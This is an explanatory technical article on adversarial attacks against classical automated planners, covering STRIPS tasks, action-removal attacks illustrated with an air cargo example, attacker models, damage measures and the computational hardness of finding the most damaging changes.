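# Attacks that make an automated planner's least-cost plan more expensive

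## How does a planner turn a problem description into a least-cost plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action before carrying it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a goal and the possible actions, each with a cost, and computes a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at low cost. *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* (Vallati and Chrpa, 2019) lists network security testing, urban traffic management, battery management and robot control among the uses of planning. A planner works only from its description, so anyone who can alter the description may be able to alter the plan. A well-chosen alteration can greatly raise the cost of the least-cost plan or leave no plan at all.

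### Planning tasks and grounded actions

The standard notation is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) gives a compact version, in which a planning task consists of a set of facts V, a set of actions A, an initial state I and a goal G. A fact is a statement that can be true or false, such as "cargo 1 is at SFO". A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and any fact outside the set is false. The goal is also a set of facts, and a state satisfies it if it contains all of them, whatever else it contains.

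Each action a has a precondition pre(a), which must hold before anyone can carry the action out, a set add(a) of facts that it makes true, a set del(a) of facts that it makes false, and a cost c(a) of zero or more. Carrying out a in a state s produces the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

or, in words, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from I, meets each precondition as it comes up and ends in a state that satisfies G. The plan cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A task with no plan is unsolvable, and by convention its plan cost is infinite. The model is a strict one: every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions.

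*Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) uses a small air freight problem with two airports, San Francisco (SFO) and New York (JFK), as its sample task. Cargo 1 and plane 1 start at SFO, and cargo 2 and plane 2 start at JFK. The goal is to swap the cargoes, and the planes may end up anywhere. The planner can use three kinds of action, and every action costs 1.

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
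|---|---|---|---|
| Load cargo c into plane p at airport a | c at a, p at a | c in p | c at a |
| Unload cargo c from plane p at airport a | c in p, p at a | c at a | c in p |
| Fly plane p from airport a to airport b | p at a | p at b | p at a |

These rows are templates. Grounding fills in every parameter with a real object to produce a grounded action, such as "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO". With two cargoes, two planes and two airports, there are 8 loads, 8 unloads and 4 flights (leaving out flights from an airport to itself), for a total of 20 grounded actions.

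People seldom write such a list by hand. In PDDL, the dominant language for planning problems, they write one file with the templates for a whole class of problems and a second file with the objects, initial state and goal of one problem. The planner then grounds the templates, which can turn two short files into thousands of grounded actions. A removal attack makes chosen grounded actions unavailable.

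The grounded task defines a graph. Each state is a node, and each grounded action possible in that state is an edge to the state it produces. In the air cargo task, each of the two planes can be at either airport, and each of the two cargos can be at either airport or in either plane, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 reachable states. Four of them satisfy the goal, one for each way of parking the planes. Four edges leave the initial state: load cargo 1, load cargo 2, fly plane 1, and fly plane 2. A plan is a path from the initial state to any goal state, and an optimal plan is a shortest path, with edge costs as lengths.

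The least cost for the swap is 6, which one can show without drawing the graph. Each cargo has to go into a plane and come out again, which takes four actions. Cargo 1 also needs a flight from SFO to JFK, and cargo 2 needs one in the other direction, so no plan can cost less than 6. Plane 1 can do the whole job for that price:

1. Load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO.
2. Fly plane 1 from SFO to JFK.
3. Unload cargo 1 from plane 1 at JFK.
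4. Load cargo 2 into plane 1 at JFK.
5. Fly plane 1 from JFK to SFO.
6. Unload cargo 2 from plane 1 at SFO.

Plane 2 can also do it alone for 6, starting with cargo 2 at JFK and bringing cargo 1 back. Or each plane can carry the cargo that starts beside it, also for 6. Even this toy problem has 24 different least-cost plans, counting every order in which the steps can interleave, and the number varies greatly from one planning task to another.

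### Searching for the cheapest plan

A computer can explore the whole graph when there are only 64 states. Realistic tasks have too many states for this, because n facts allow up to 2ⁿ states. A Rubik's cube, for example, has more than 43 quintillion. Behnke and Steinmetz credit Tom Bylander's 1994 work with proving that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan, or any plan within a given cost, is PSPACE-complete. Both problems are therefore among the hardest a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and no known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. Planners therefore build the graph piece by piece and try to explore only the relevant parts.

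The best-known algorithm for finding a least-cost plan is A*, from 1968. For every state s that the search has reached, A* records g(s), the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the initial state, and h(s), a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. At each step, A* picks the state with the smallest sum f(s) = g(s) + h(s) from those waiting to be expanded, and adds the states reachable from it by one action. It stops when it picks a goal state. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, no path to a goal has a lower cost than the one found, because a state on any such path would have had a smaller f and A* would have picked it first.

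How much work this saves depends on the heuristic. A crude heuristic for the air cargo task counts the goal facts that are not yet true. Each action can make at most one of them true, so the count never overestimates the remaining cost. At the start the count is 2, while the true cost is 6. Loading cargo 1 into plane 1 is a useful first step and flying plane 1 to JFK empty is a wasted one, but both lead to states with f = 1 + 2 = 3, even though the least-cost plan that begins with the empty flight costs 7. On a grid map, the usual heuristics are the straight-line distance to the goal and the Manhattan distance, which counts the columns and rows between the two cells.

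An optimal planner guarantees a least-cost plan, while a satisficing planner looks for a good plan quickly without that guarantee. Research groups compare both kinds on common benchmark tasks at the International Planning Competition. In its 2023 numeric track, an optimal planner earned a point for each task it solved within 30 minutes. A satisficing planner earned the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of its own, so a plan with twice the reference cost earned half a point. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that the classical tracks that year had the same two categories and a third, called agile.

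If an optimal planner returns a more expensive plan after an attack changes the task, then the task's least-cost plan has become more expensive. A satisficing planner may return a more expensive plan only because the change led its search to a different plan, so the increase doesn't show that the attack raised the least cost.

Fast Downward is a general-purpose planner: it accepts any task in the supported part of PDDL and has no built-in knowledge of airports or mazes. Malte Helmert's *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), first published in a journal in 2006, describes its design. The planner works in three phases. The first, translation, grounds the task and regroups the facts into variables with several values, so that four true-or-false facts about where cargo 1 is become one variable with four possible values. The second compiles the data structures that the heuristics need, and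 the third searches forward from the initial state. Users can choose the search method. With A* and a heuristic that never overestimates, Fast Downward is an optimal planner. With greedy best-first search, which ranks states by h alone and ignores the cost already incurred, it is a satisficing planner, and in this mode it won the non-optimising track of the 2004 competition.

### Replanning on the move

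The planner described so far computes the entire plan before anyone acts, which Vie and colleagues call offline planning. This gives it time to optimise the plan but limits how much it can adapt. An online planner updates the plan as the agent moves and finds out more.

D* Lite is an online path planner. Koenig and Likhachev (2002) describe it guiding a robot across unknown terrain divided into square cells. The robot can see only whether the adjacent cells are passable. It assumes that every unobserved cell is passable, computes a shortest path to the goal on that assumption and sets off. When it meets a blocked cell, it marks the cell on its map and computes a new shortest path from where it stands.

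The robot could rerun A* from scratch each time, but that can take minutes on large terrains. D* Lite reuses earlier work instead. For each cell, it stores an estimate of the distance to the goal. It also computes a second estimate by adding the cost of a step to each neighbouring cell to that neighbour's stored distance and taking the smallest sum. If the two estimates are equal, the cell does not need repair. A newly discovered obstacle makes them differ in nearby cells. D* Lite puts the affected cells in a queue and repairs them in order of their relevance to the robot's path. It stops as soon as it has a correct shortest path from the robot's own cell, which leaves most of the map untouched. However, IDM Lab's *Project "Fast Replanning (Incremental Heuristic Search)"*, a page about Koenig's research, reports that D* Lite runs much faster than A* in some situations and much slower in others,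 depending on the grid and on programming details.

Vie and colleagues describe D* Lite and Fast Downward as two dominant planning algorithms in commercial applications. The uses they go on to name are narrower. For Fast Downward they point to planners built on it that won competition tracks. For path-finding they mention an American military programme for unmanned ground vehicles and prototypes of Mars rovers, and both of those used D*, the older algorithm whose behaviour D* Lite reproduces with simpler code. The descendants of D* Lite have a firmer record. According to IDM Lab, a combination of D* Lite with another algorithm planned long manoeuvres, such as crossing car parks and making complex U-turns, for Carnegie Mellon University's winning car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. A relative called Field D* went further afield: Carsten, Rankin and colleagues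 (2007), in *Global Path Planning on-board the Mars Exploration Rovers*, report its integration into flight software that went up to the two rovers on Mars in the summer of 2006. (Vie and colleagues give Mars rover navigation as their example of offline planning, which fits those rovers poorly after that date.)

### Planning in an autonomous vehicle

A self-driving car has several planners. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) divides the work into mission, behavioural and motion planning, for the long, medium and short term, and other surveys use much the same layers under slightly different names. The top layer, route planning, takes the car's position from satellite navigation and finds a path through the road network to the destination. The behavioural layer decides how to respond to nearby traffic, such as by following the car in front, changing lanes or yielding. Below it, the trajectory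 planner works out the positions, headings and speeds that the car should pass through over a short horizon. Feedback controllers then steer and accelerate the car to keep it close to that trajectory.

Route planning fits the classical model almost exactly. Junctions are states, road segments are actions, and distance or travel time is the cost, so the shortest route is an optimal plan. Any road network can be translated into a STRIPS task with one fact for each junction ("the car is at junction 12") and one action for each road segment, which deletes one such fact and adds another. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) names A*, D* and Dijkstra's algorithm (in effect, A* with a heuristic of zero) as the representative methods. It calls route planning a static problem because the route does not depend on moment-to-moment interactions with other road users. But the *Survey of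 Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) allows for live traffic data in route planning, which becomes an online problem once road costs change during the journey.

The lower layers resemble the model but don't fit it exactly. The behavioural layer chooses from a short list of discrete actions, but the result of a lane change depends on what the driver in the next lane does, whereas a STRIPS action has a single fixed outcome. Trajectory planning uses continuous quantities, and *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey from the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Brazil, lists graph search as one of four families of methods, alongside sampling, curve interpolation and numerical optimisation. Where a trajectory planner divides space into cells and searches for a low-cost path across them, blocking a cell works much like removing an action. A numerical optimiser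 has no list of actions to remove from, so an attacker would have to distort its costs or constraints instead. Results about STRIPS tasks therefore apply fairly directly to a car's route planner, but only by analogy to the rest of the car.

### The honest description

Vie and colleagues point out that existing planning algorithms assume there is no adversary. Vallati and Chrpa similarly observe that researchers have built planning engines for good-quality models written carefully by planning experts. The clean-up steps in those engines handle a limited range of problems, such as symmetries that would make the search repeat itself, and do not check for tampering. Online replanning does not help by itself, because D* Lite makes the same repairs whether a report of a blocked cell is true or false. Optimality does not help either, because it is guaranteed only for the task in the planner's input.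 If someone has deleted "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" from that input, an optimal planner will return a least-cost plan for the altered task.

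## What can an attacker change, and what counts as success?

Deleting only "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" would gain the attacker nothing, because plane 2 can still fetch both cargoes and the least cost stays at 6. The attacker has to find the right combination of changes, which depends on what the attacker can alter and how one measures the harm.

### The removal problem

Vie and colleagues state the attack as an optimisation problem. Let O be the task's set of grounded actions, and let C*(O) be the cost of the cheapest plan that uses only actions from O, with C*(O) = ∞ if no such plan exists. An attacker with a budget of k looks for a set R of actions that solves

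maximise C*(O \ R), subject to R ⊆ O and |R| ≤ k

or, in words, for the k or fewer actions whose removal makes the cheapest remaining plan as expensive as possible. The initial state, the goal and the costs of the other actions stay the same. Vie and colleagues ask for exactly k removals, which comes to the same thing. Any plan that avoids the removed actions was already available before the attack, so a further removal can never lower the least cost. They keep k at ten or less, while O usually contains thousands of actions.

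Removing one action can delete many edges of the state graph, whereas a removal on a road map cuts only one road segment. In the air cargo task, "Load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" is possible in 8 of the 64 states, because cargo 2 and plane 2 may be anywhere. Removing that action therefore deletes eight edges.

Operations researchers have long studied interdiction, in which an opponent removes parts of a network to lengthen someone else's shortest path. *Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) models a saboteur who acts first and a planner who then finds the best plan still available. Vie and colleagues then introduced the security formulation, with a budget of grounded actions and a range of attackers who differ in when they act and how much they know.

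### The air cargo task under attack

The attacker cannot raise the cost of the swap by deleting a single action. The plan that uses only plane 1 and the plan that uses only plane 2 have no action in common, so any one deletion leaves at least one of them intact, at a cost of 6.

Two removals can be enough. Suppose the attacker deletes "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" and "load cargo 2 into plane 2 at JFK". Each cargo can now leave only in the plane that starts at the other airport, so both planes have to fly across empty before they can pick anything up:

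1. Fly plane 2 from JFK to SFO.
2. Load cargo 1 into plane 2 at SFO.
3. Fly plane 2 from SFO to JFK.
4. Unload cargo 1 from plane 2 at JFK.
5. Fly plane 1 from SFO to JFK.
6. Load cargo 2 into plane 1 at JFK.
7. Fly plane 1 from JFK to SFO.
8. Unload cargo 2 from plane 1 at SFO.

The minimum plan cost is now 8. Loading and unloading still take four actions, and each plane needs two flights, one to reach its cargo and one to deliver it.

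If the attacker instead deletes the two actions that load cargo 1 into plane 1 and into plane 2 at SFO, cargo 1 can never leave and the task is unsolvable.

The task is small enough to check every combination. Its 20 grounded actions form 190 pairs, of which 163 leave the least cost at 6, 4 raise it to 8 and 23 make the task unsolvable. An attacker who picked pairs at random would fail about six times in seven. Because the definition gives an unsolvable task infinite cost, an attacker who follows it exactly with k = 2 will always choose one of the 23 pairs that make the task unsolvable over the 4 that force a detour.

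### Changing other parts of the task

In *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024) study how an interested party can change the environment in which someone else will plan. They note that any element of the environment could be added or removed, but they follow earlier work in allowing only the removal of actions. This restriction is less limiting than it may seem, because many other changes amount to removing actions.

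| Part of the task | Physical example | Can one write it as a removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | A faulty loader that cannot serve plane 1 | It already is one |
| Obstacles | A van across a lane, a wall in a maze | Yes: remove every move into the blocked cell |
| Initial state | A database that lists a plane at the wrong airport | Only if the change does no more than disable actions |
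| Action costs | Congestion on a road | Yes, if the action has a more expensive duplicate |
| Goal | An extra requirement in an order | Yes, with special "finish" actions |

The size of an attacker's budget depends on what counts as one change. On a grid where a robot moves up, down, left and right, a wall in an open cell removes up to four moves into that cell. Vie and colleagues' abstract describes their maze attack as the removal of a single action, but in the experiment the attacker places one wall, which can remove four. Speicher and colleagues assign a cost to each change instead of counting changes, and in some of their tasks the saboteur must get into position first. For example, to cut a road, the saboteur must travel to one end of it through the same network, using only uncut roads.

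An attacker can in effect remove actions by changing the initial state, if that state contains facts that exist only to make actions possible. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) uses a food delivery task in which a driver can take a truck between two places only if the state contains a link between them. Deleting one link disables every drive along that road, for any truck and any driver. Any action can be made removable in this way by giving it an extra precondition, "this action is enabled", which is true at the start and which no action can restore. Deleting that fact from the initial state then removes the action.

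Other changes to the initial state have no such translation. In the food delivery task, the truck starts at the depot and the driver at the coffee shop, with no way to walk between them, so no plan exists. To explain such failures, Gigante and colleagues look for the smallest change that repairs the task, which here is moving the driver to the depot. An attacker could make the same change in reverse. Each edit flips one fact, so moving the driver takes two edits. Deleting the driver's location takes only one, but a simple consistency check could catch a driver with no location. Gigante and colleagues add plausibility constraints to exclude such impossible states, including one with the truck in two places at once.

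They also allow edits to preconditions, one state at a time, which is much finer-grained than removal. By their count, making "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" unavailable would take at least eight edits, one for each reachable state in which it is possible.

Removing an action is the extreme case of raising its cost, where the action becomes so expensive that any detour costs less. *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) lets an attacker add to the lengths of a network's edges and limits the total addition, which also changes how hard the best attack is to compute. A finite increase can never make a task unsolvable. It can be expressed as a removal if the action has a duplicate with the same effects and a higher cost, because deleting the original leaves only the duplicate.

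A change to the goal raises the least cost only if it rules out some final states that were acceptable before. The original air cargo goal lets the planes finish anywhere. If the attacker requires both planes to end at JFK, the least cost rises from 6 to 7, because one plane has to make an extra flight. The attacker can also get this effect by removing actions, if the task is first rewritten so that its goal is the single fact "finished" and it has four zero-cost "finish" actions, one for each way of parking the planes. The attacker then deletes the three "finish" actions that don't require both planes to be at JFK.

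All these translations concern the planner's input, and their effect depends on whether the altered input is true. If someone blocks a road, the planner is right to avoid it and the agent has to take a detour. If someone only reports a blockage, the agent takes the same detour even though the road is open. A false initial state can also do damage that doesn't show up in the plan cost. Suppose a record lists cargo 1 at JFK when it is still at SFO. The planner returns a three-step plan that moves only cargo 2, so the plan cost falls from 6 to 3, but cargo 1 stays at SFO.

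### What the attacker knows

Vie and colleagues distinguish five attackers. An offline attacker makes every change before planning starts, while an online attacker makes changes as the agent carries out its plan.

| Attacker | Timing | Knows the agent's state | Knows the search heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, with heuristic | Online | Current and next | Yes |
| With heuristic | Online | Current | Yes |
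| Black-box | Online | Current | No |
| With heuristic | Offline | Initial | Yes |
| Black-box | Offline | Initial | No |

An offline attacker cannot know the next state, because the agent has not begun to move. An online attacker who does not know the next state has to guess where the agent will go.

The planner is hidden from black-box attackers, but they still know a lot. All five attackers know the goal, and in the experiments with Fast Downward the black-box attacker also had the domain description. Someone who sees a delivery van pass without knowing its destination is a weaker attacker than any of the five.

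How much knowing the heuristic helps an attacker depends on the planner under attack. If an offline attacker faces an optimal planner, knowing the heuristic makes no difference to the removal problem, because the least cost after an attack is the same whatever heuristic the planner uses. A satisficing planner's heuristic affects which plan it returns, so knowing it could help. Vie and colleagues report results for the three online attackers and the offline black-box attacker, but not for an offline attacker who knows the heuristic, so the experiments don't show how much that knowledge helps before planning starts.

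### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of tasks on which an attack works. Vie and colleagues count an attack as successful if it makes the plan more expensive or leaves no plan at all, so a one-step detour counts the same as making the task unsolvable.

The size of the cost increase is hard to average when an attack makes some tasks unsolvable, because their cost becomes infinite. Vie and colleagues leave those tasks out of the average, so a stronger attack can look weaker. In Floortile, a benchmark domain in which robots paint floor tiles, the average increase peaked at 5.05 with four removals and was down to 3.35 with ten, probably because the larger budgets made more tasks unsolvable. The average increase is therefore hard to interpret without the number of unsolvable tasks.

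These averages also describe the plans that Fast Downward returned in a satisficing configuration. In a domain about moving data between servers, six removals lowered the average plan cost by 7. A removal cannot lower the least cost, so some of the original plans must have cost more than necessary, and the attack happened to lead the search to lower-cost ones.

Some attackers want to control the victim's route rather than raise its cost. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (2022) covers an attacker who wants to steer traffic through a particular edge, node or path, such as a toll road, a router or a series of surveillance points. The attacker can remove edges, each with its own removal cost, within a total budget. The attack succeeds if the victim's shortest path then runs through the chosen place, even if that path is only slightly longer than the original.

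According to Vie and colleagues, the attacker's ultimate goal is that the agent never reaches its destination and never finds out that it cannot. This is difficult because a planner that searches the whole graph of an unsolvable task will report that no plan exists, and somebody may then look at the input. On a large task, the planner may run out of time or memory first, which leaves the operator without a plan but doesn't show whether one exists.

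An attacker who wants to cause a delay without raising an alarm would do better to keep the task solvable. Pozanco and colleagues impose this condition on their redesigned environments, where every goal must remain reachable. Their purposes are often harmless. In one example, an agent on a grid heads for one of two goals, one up and to the left and the other up and to the right. Deleting a single upward move forces the agent to turn at once, which reveals its goal without lengthening the trip. An attacker who applied the same condition to the air cargo task would have to reject the 23 pairs that make it unsolvable and choose one of the 4 that raise the cost to 8.

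A program that checks the resulting plan against an untouched copy of the task will find no fault with it, because any plan that works with fewer actions available is also valid for the original task. A person might notice, though, that plane 2 leaves JFK empty in the eight-step plan above while cargo 2 is waiting there. Vallati and Chrpa give a similar example, a delivery task whose description has been altered so that only one truck can carry packages. The plans are all correct, but an expert would soon ask why the other trucks are idle.

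### Attacking the planner instead of the task

Removal attacks resemble the adversarial examples of machine learning, which Vie and colleagues name as an inspiration, in that a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. An attacker can alter many pixels of an image very slightly, using the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's output changes with each pixel, to find the most harmful direction. Removal attacks have no gradient to follow, because a grounded action is either in the task or not. An optimal planner under a removal attack also still solves the altered task correctly, whereas a classifier that takes a doctored picture of a stop sign for a speed limit sign has made a mistake. Neural networks that solve logical problems fail more as image classifiers do. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports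 fooling NeuroSAT, a network that judges whether a logical formula can be true, on the overwhelming majority of instances by altering 5% of the formula's literals, its smallest parts.

An attacker can also target a conventional solver without worsening the best solution to its problem. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, do this to scheduling and routing problems by loosening a constraint or lowering a cost, so if the answer gets worse, the solver is at fault. On the hardest altered problems they found, the performance of Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, dropped by more than 20% within the time limit. The equivalent attack in planning would add actions or lower the cost of existing ones. Given enough time, an optimal planner is immune to this kind of attack, but not to removals, which raise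 the least cost itself.

Vallati and Chrpa study an attacker who tries to increase the planner's running time without changing its answers. They describe this attacker as partly a narrative device, because careless modelling can cause the same trouble. They require plan equivalence, which means the altered task must have exactly the same plans as the original, so the attacker cannot make removals that eliminate a plan. The attacker can add clutter, and they tested three kinds of it on five satisficing planners and five benchmark domains, with 20 tasks per domain and five minutes per run.

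The mildest clutter was useless objects, which added about 10% to the number of objects of each type. No plan can use them, but the planner may have to ground them before it can discard them. The worst average slowdown was 57%, for a planner called LPG in one domain, while a different planner became 6% faster in another domain. The second kind of clutter was an action whose precondition can never hold, such as one that requires a ball to be in a room and in a robot's gripper at the same time. Most planners discarded these actions with little slowdown, except in Gripper, a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms. There, LPG took 16 times as long as before.

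The worst damage came from actions that lead to dead ends. In Gripper, Vallati and Chrpa added a faulty version of "drop" that empties the gripper without putting the ball anywhere. Since the goal requires every ball to be in some room, no plan can include this action, but a planner may have to explore many states before it can rule the action out. They also merged the action with "move", which gives it more parameters and so many more grounded versions, and placed it at the top of the domain file, because earlier evidence suggested that planners would consider it more often there. With this one addition, the planner LPG took 34 times as long on average on the tasks it still solved, and the planner Madagascar solved only half as many tasks as before.

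The quality of the plans did not change significantly, so checking their cost and validity would not have revealed the attack. The victim would notice only that planning took longer and that, on some tasks, the planner ran out of time without finding a plan. Vie and colleagues point out that removals can also slow a planner down, because it may have to search deeper to find a plan that still works. Vallati and Chrpa left optimal planners for future work.

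## How hard is it to find the most damaging change?

The air cargo task has only 190 pairs of grounded actions, so a computer can try every pair. A task with 1,000 grounded actions has about 166 million sets of three and more than 10²³ sets of ten. An attacker would therefore want a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Most complexity theorists believe no such method exists. The basic hardness result comes from road maps, where planning itself is easy.

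### Most vital arcs

In a graph where each arc has a length, the k most vital arcs for two nodes s and t are the k arcs whose removal lengthens the shortest path from s to t the most. Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber (1995), in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes*, proved that finding these arcs is NP-hard in both directed and undirected graphs, even if every arc has length 1. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on all inputs.

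Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues (2018) show where the difficulty comes from with a proof in *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges*. They start from vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether h nodes of a given graph can touch all its edges. They then build a road network in which each node of that graph becomes one road. Each edge becomes a bundle of parallel routes linking the roads of its two end nodes, with too many routes for the attacker to cut. Every edge of the graph thus creates a way from s to t, 7 or 8 units long, that uses the roads of both its end nodes, and the attacker can close it only by cutting one of those two roads. All other ways from s to t are at least 9 units long, so h cuts can lengthen the shortest path from 7 to 9 exactly when h nodes can touch every edge. The problem is hard because the routes overlap, and a small budget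 is enough only if the attacker finds cuts that each close many of them.

It is also hard to force traffic onto a chosen path at the lowest removal cost. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* proves that this problem is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost on every network.

### Settling for a share of the damage

An attacker might settle for a guaranteed share of the greatest possible damage. Khachiyan, Boros, Borys and colleagues (2008), in *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems*, proved that this is also NP-hard if the share is more than half. If some k removals would make the shortest path 100 units long, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find k removals that make it at least 51, unless P = NP. They also showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee reaching a target path length with a number of removals within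 a factor of about 1.36 of the minimum.

Bazgan and colleagues point out that the factor of 2 depends on arcs of length zero. For graphs in which every edge has length 1, they prove a weaker bound, just under 4/3. The factor of 2 applies to planning tasks because they may contain zero-cost actions.

Lee (2016), in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, proves a much stronger result, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, says that for a certain family of constraint puzzles, it is NP-hard to distinguish those in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied together from those in which hardly any can. If the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction of the greatest achievable path length, however small, even if the algorithm may exceed the budget by a constant factor. For directed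 graphs, if k removals could stretch the shortest path to length l, the same assumption makes it NP-hard to find k removals that stretch it beyond a constant times √l. Ignoring the constant, an attacker who could stretch the path to 10,000 might have no efficient way to get beyond 100.

### Where the problem becomes easy

Bazgan and colleagues note that an algorithm can find the single most vital edge (k = 1) in almost linear time. For any fixed k, an attacker can try every set of k edges and recompute the shortest path each time. The number of sets grows roughly as the number of edges to the power k, and there is evidence that no algorithm can avoid having k in the exponent of its running time.

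Bazgan and colleagues credit Baier and colleagues with showing that the smallest possible increase, one unit, is also easy to achieve. To lengthen the route by at least that much, the attacker has to break every current shortest path. The edges on those paths form a smaller graph, and a minimum cut of that graph, the smallest set of edges that separates s from t, breaks them all. Efficient algorithms can find this cut. Achieving an increase of two units is already NP-hard, because the attacker must also break paths slightly longer than the shortest.

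Other restrictions have equally sharp borders.

| Restriction | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Increase wanted | 1 | 2 |
| Paths to destroy | All with up to 3 edges | All with up to 4 edges |
| Greatest distance between any two nodes | 2 | 3 |
| Attacker's budget | A separate limit at each node | One limit for the whole network |
| Shape of the network | Series-parallel | Planar |

The first three rows assume undirected edges of length 1. Bazgan and colleagues cover the increases and distances. *Extending Courcelle's Theorem with Optimality Predicates* (2026) gives the hardness result for paths of up to four edges and a fast algorithm for short paths in networks that are close to trees.

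The problem is easy when each node has its own limit on how many roads out of it can be cut, because the attacker never has to choose between distant parts of the network. Khachiyan and colleagues solve this version with an extension of Dijkstra's algorithm that works backwards from t. At each node, it treats the best roads out as cut, up to the limit there, and sends the traveller along the next best.

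A series-parallel network consists of smaller networks joined end to end or side by side, so an algorithm can solve the parts and combine the answers. Real road maps are seldom that simple. They are closer to planar graphs, which can be drawn without any edges crossing. Pan and Schild (2018) prove in *Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs* that the directed problem remains NP-complete on planar graphs.

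### From arcs to actions

Vie and colleagues use these results to prove that finding the best removal attack on a planning task is NP-hard. Their proof uses the earlier translation of road networks into STRIPS tasks, which has one fact for each node and one grounded action for each arc. The initial state is "at node s", the goal is "at node t", and each action's cost is the length of its arc.

The state graph of this task is the road map, so a plan is a path with the same cost, and deleting a grounded action deletes exactly one arc. The k most damaging actions to remove are therefore the k most vital arcs. Translating the map takes little time, so a fast method for attacking every planning task would also find the most vital arcs quickly. The translation preserves all costs, so the limits on approximation also apply to planning. The translation works unchanged only for directed graphs, because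 a two-way road becomes two actions and the attacker would have to remove both.

Some algorithms for removing roads also work for removing actions. Bazgan and colleagues describe one that finds a shortest path, deletes all its edges and repeats until the shortest path has reached a target length ℓ. Any successful attack has to cut at least one edge of each of these paths, so the algorithm uses at most ℓ times as many removals as necessary. An attacker can do the same to grounded actions by using an optimal planner instead of the path-finder, but this can remove far more actions than necessary. In the air cargo task, the planner might first return the plan that uses only plane 1 and then the plan that uses only plane 2. Deleting all the actions in both plans takes 12 removals, although 2 are enough to raise the cost.

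To raise the least cost, the attacker must remove at least one action from the current least-cost plan. When the attacker can remove only one action (k = 1), an exact method is therefore to find that plan and test the removal of each of its p actions in turn, which takes p + 1 runs of the planner. For larger budgets, Vie and colleagues propose testing combinations of actions from that same plan, but this can miss every successful attack. For example, if the plan for the air cargo task uses only plane 1, removing any two of its actions doesn't raise the cost, because plane 2 can still do the job alone.

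The attacker has to compute a new plan after each deletion and choose the next deletion from that plan. Bazgan and colleagues describe this method for paths and credit it to Golovach and Thilikos. With plans of 50 actions and a budget of three deletions, it may take 1 + 50 + 50² + 50³ = 127,551 planner runs, far fewer than the 166 million needed to try every set of three. With a budget of ten, it could take about 10¹⁷ runs.

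### Why NP-hardness understates the difficulty

The tasks in Vie and colleagues' proof are very easy to plan for. Only one fact is true at a time, and Dijkstra's algorithm quickly finds a least-cost plan, so the only hard part is choosing the removals. For planning tasks in general, finding a least-cost plan is also hard.

As a yes-or-no question, the attacker's problem is whether k or fewer removals can raise the least cost to at least h. If k is 0, the question is whether the original task already has a least cost of at least h. This is the reverse of Bylander's question of whether a plan exists within a given cost, which is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm with polynomial memory can answer either question by answering the other and swapping "yes" and "no", so the attacker's problem is PSPACE-hard even when k is 0.

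This also makes attacks hard to check. Measuring the damage from removing actions in a general planning task requires solving another optimal planning problem, whereas anyone can check the effect of cutting roads by deleting them from the map and quickly computing the new shortest path.

Behnke and Steinmetz show that the attacker's problem is no harder than PSPACE either. They study Stackelberg planning, with the attacker as the leader and the planner as the follower, and prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a leader with a given budget can raise the follower's least cost to a given level. A removal attack fits this form if every grounded action requires an "enabled" fact that the leader can delete at a cost of 1.

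For removal attacks, the upper bound holds because a computer can go through all sets of k or fewer actions one by one. For each set, it checks in polynomial memory whether a plan with cost below h remains after the removal, reusing the same memory each time. This may take astronomically long. In terms of memory, though, finding the worst attack on a task is no harder than finding the task's least-cost plan.

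### A change to which every response is costly

PSPACE is too broad a class to show how planning and attacking differ in difficulty when plans are short. If the lengths of all relevant plans are at most polynomial in the size of the task, finding a plan within a given cost is NP-complete, because one can check a proposed plan by stepping through it. The attacker has to decide whether some change makes every possible response costly, which is more complicated. Even after guessing the right change, one would still have to rule out every low-cost plan, and in general nobody knows a short proof that none exists.

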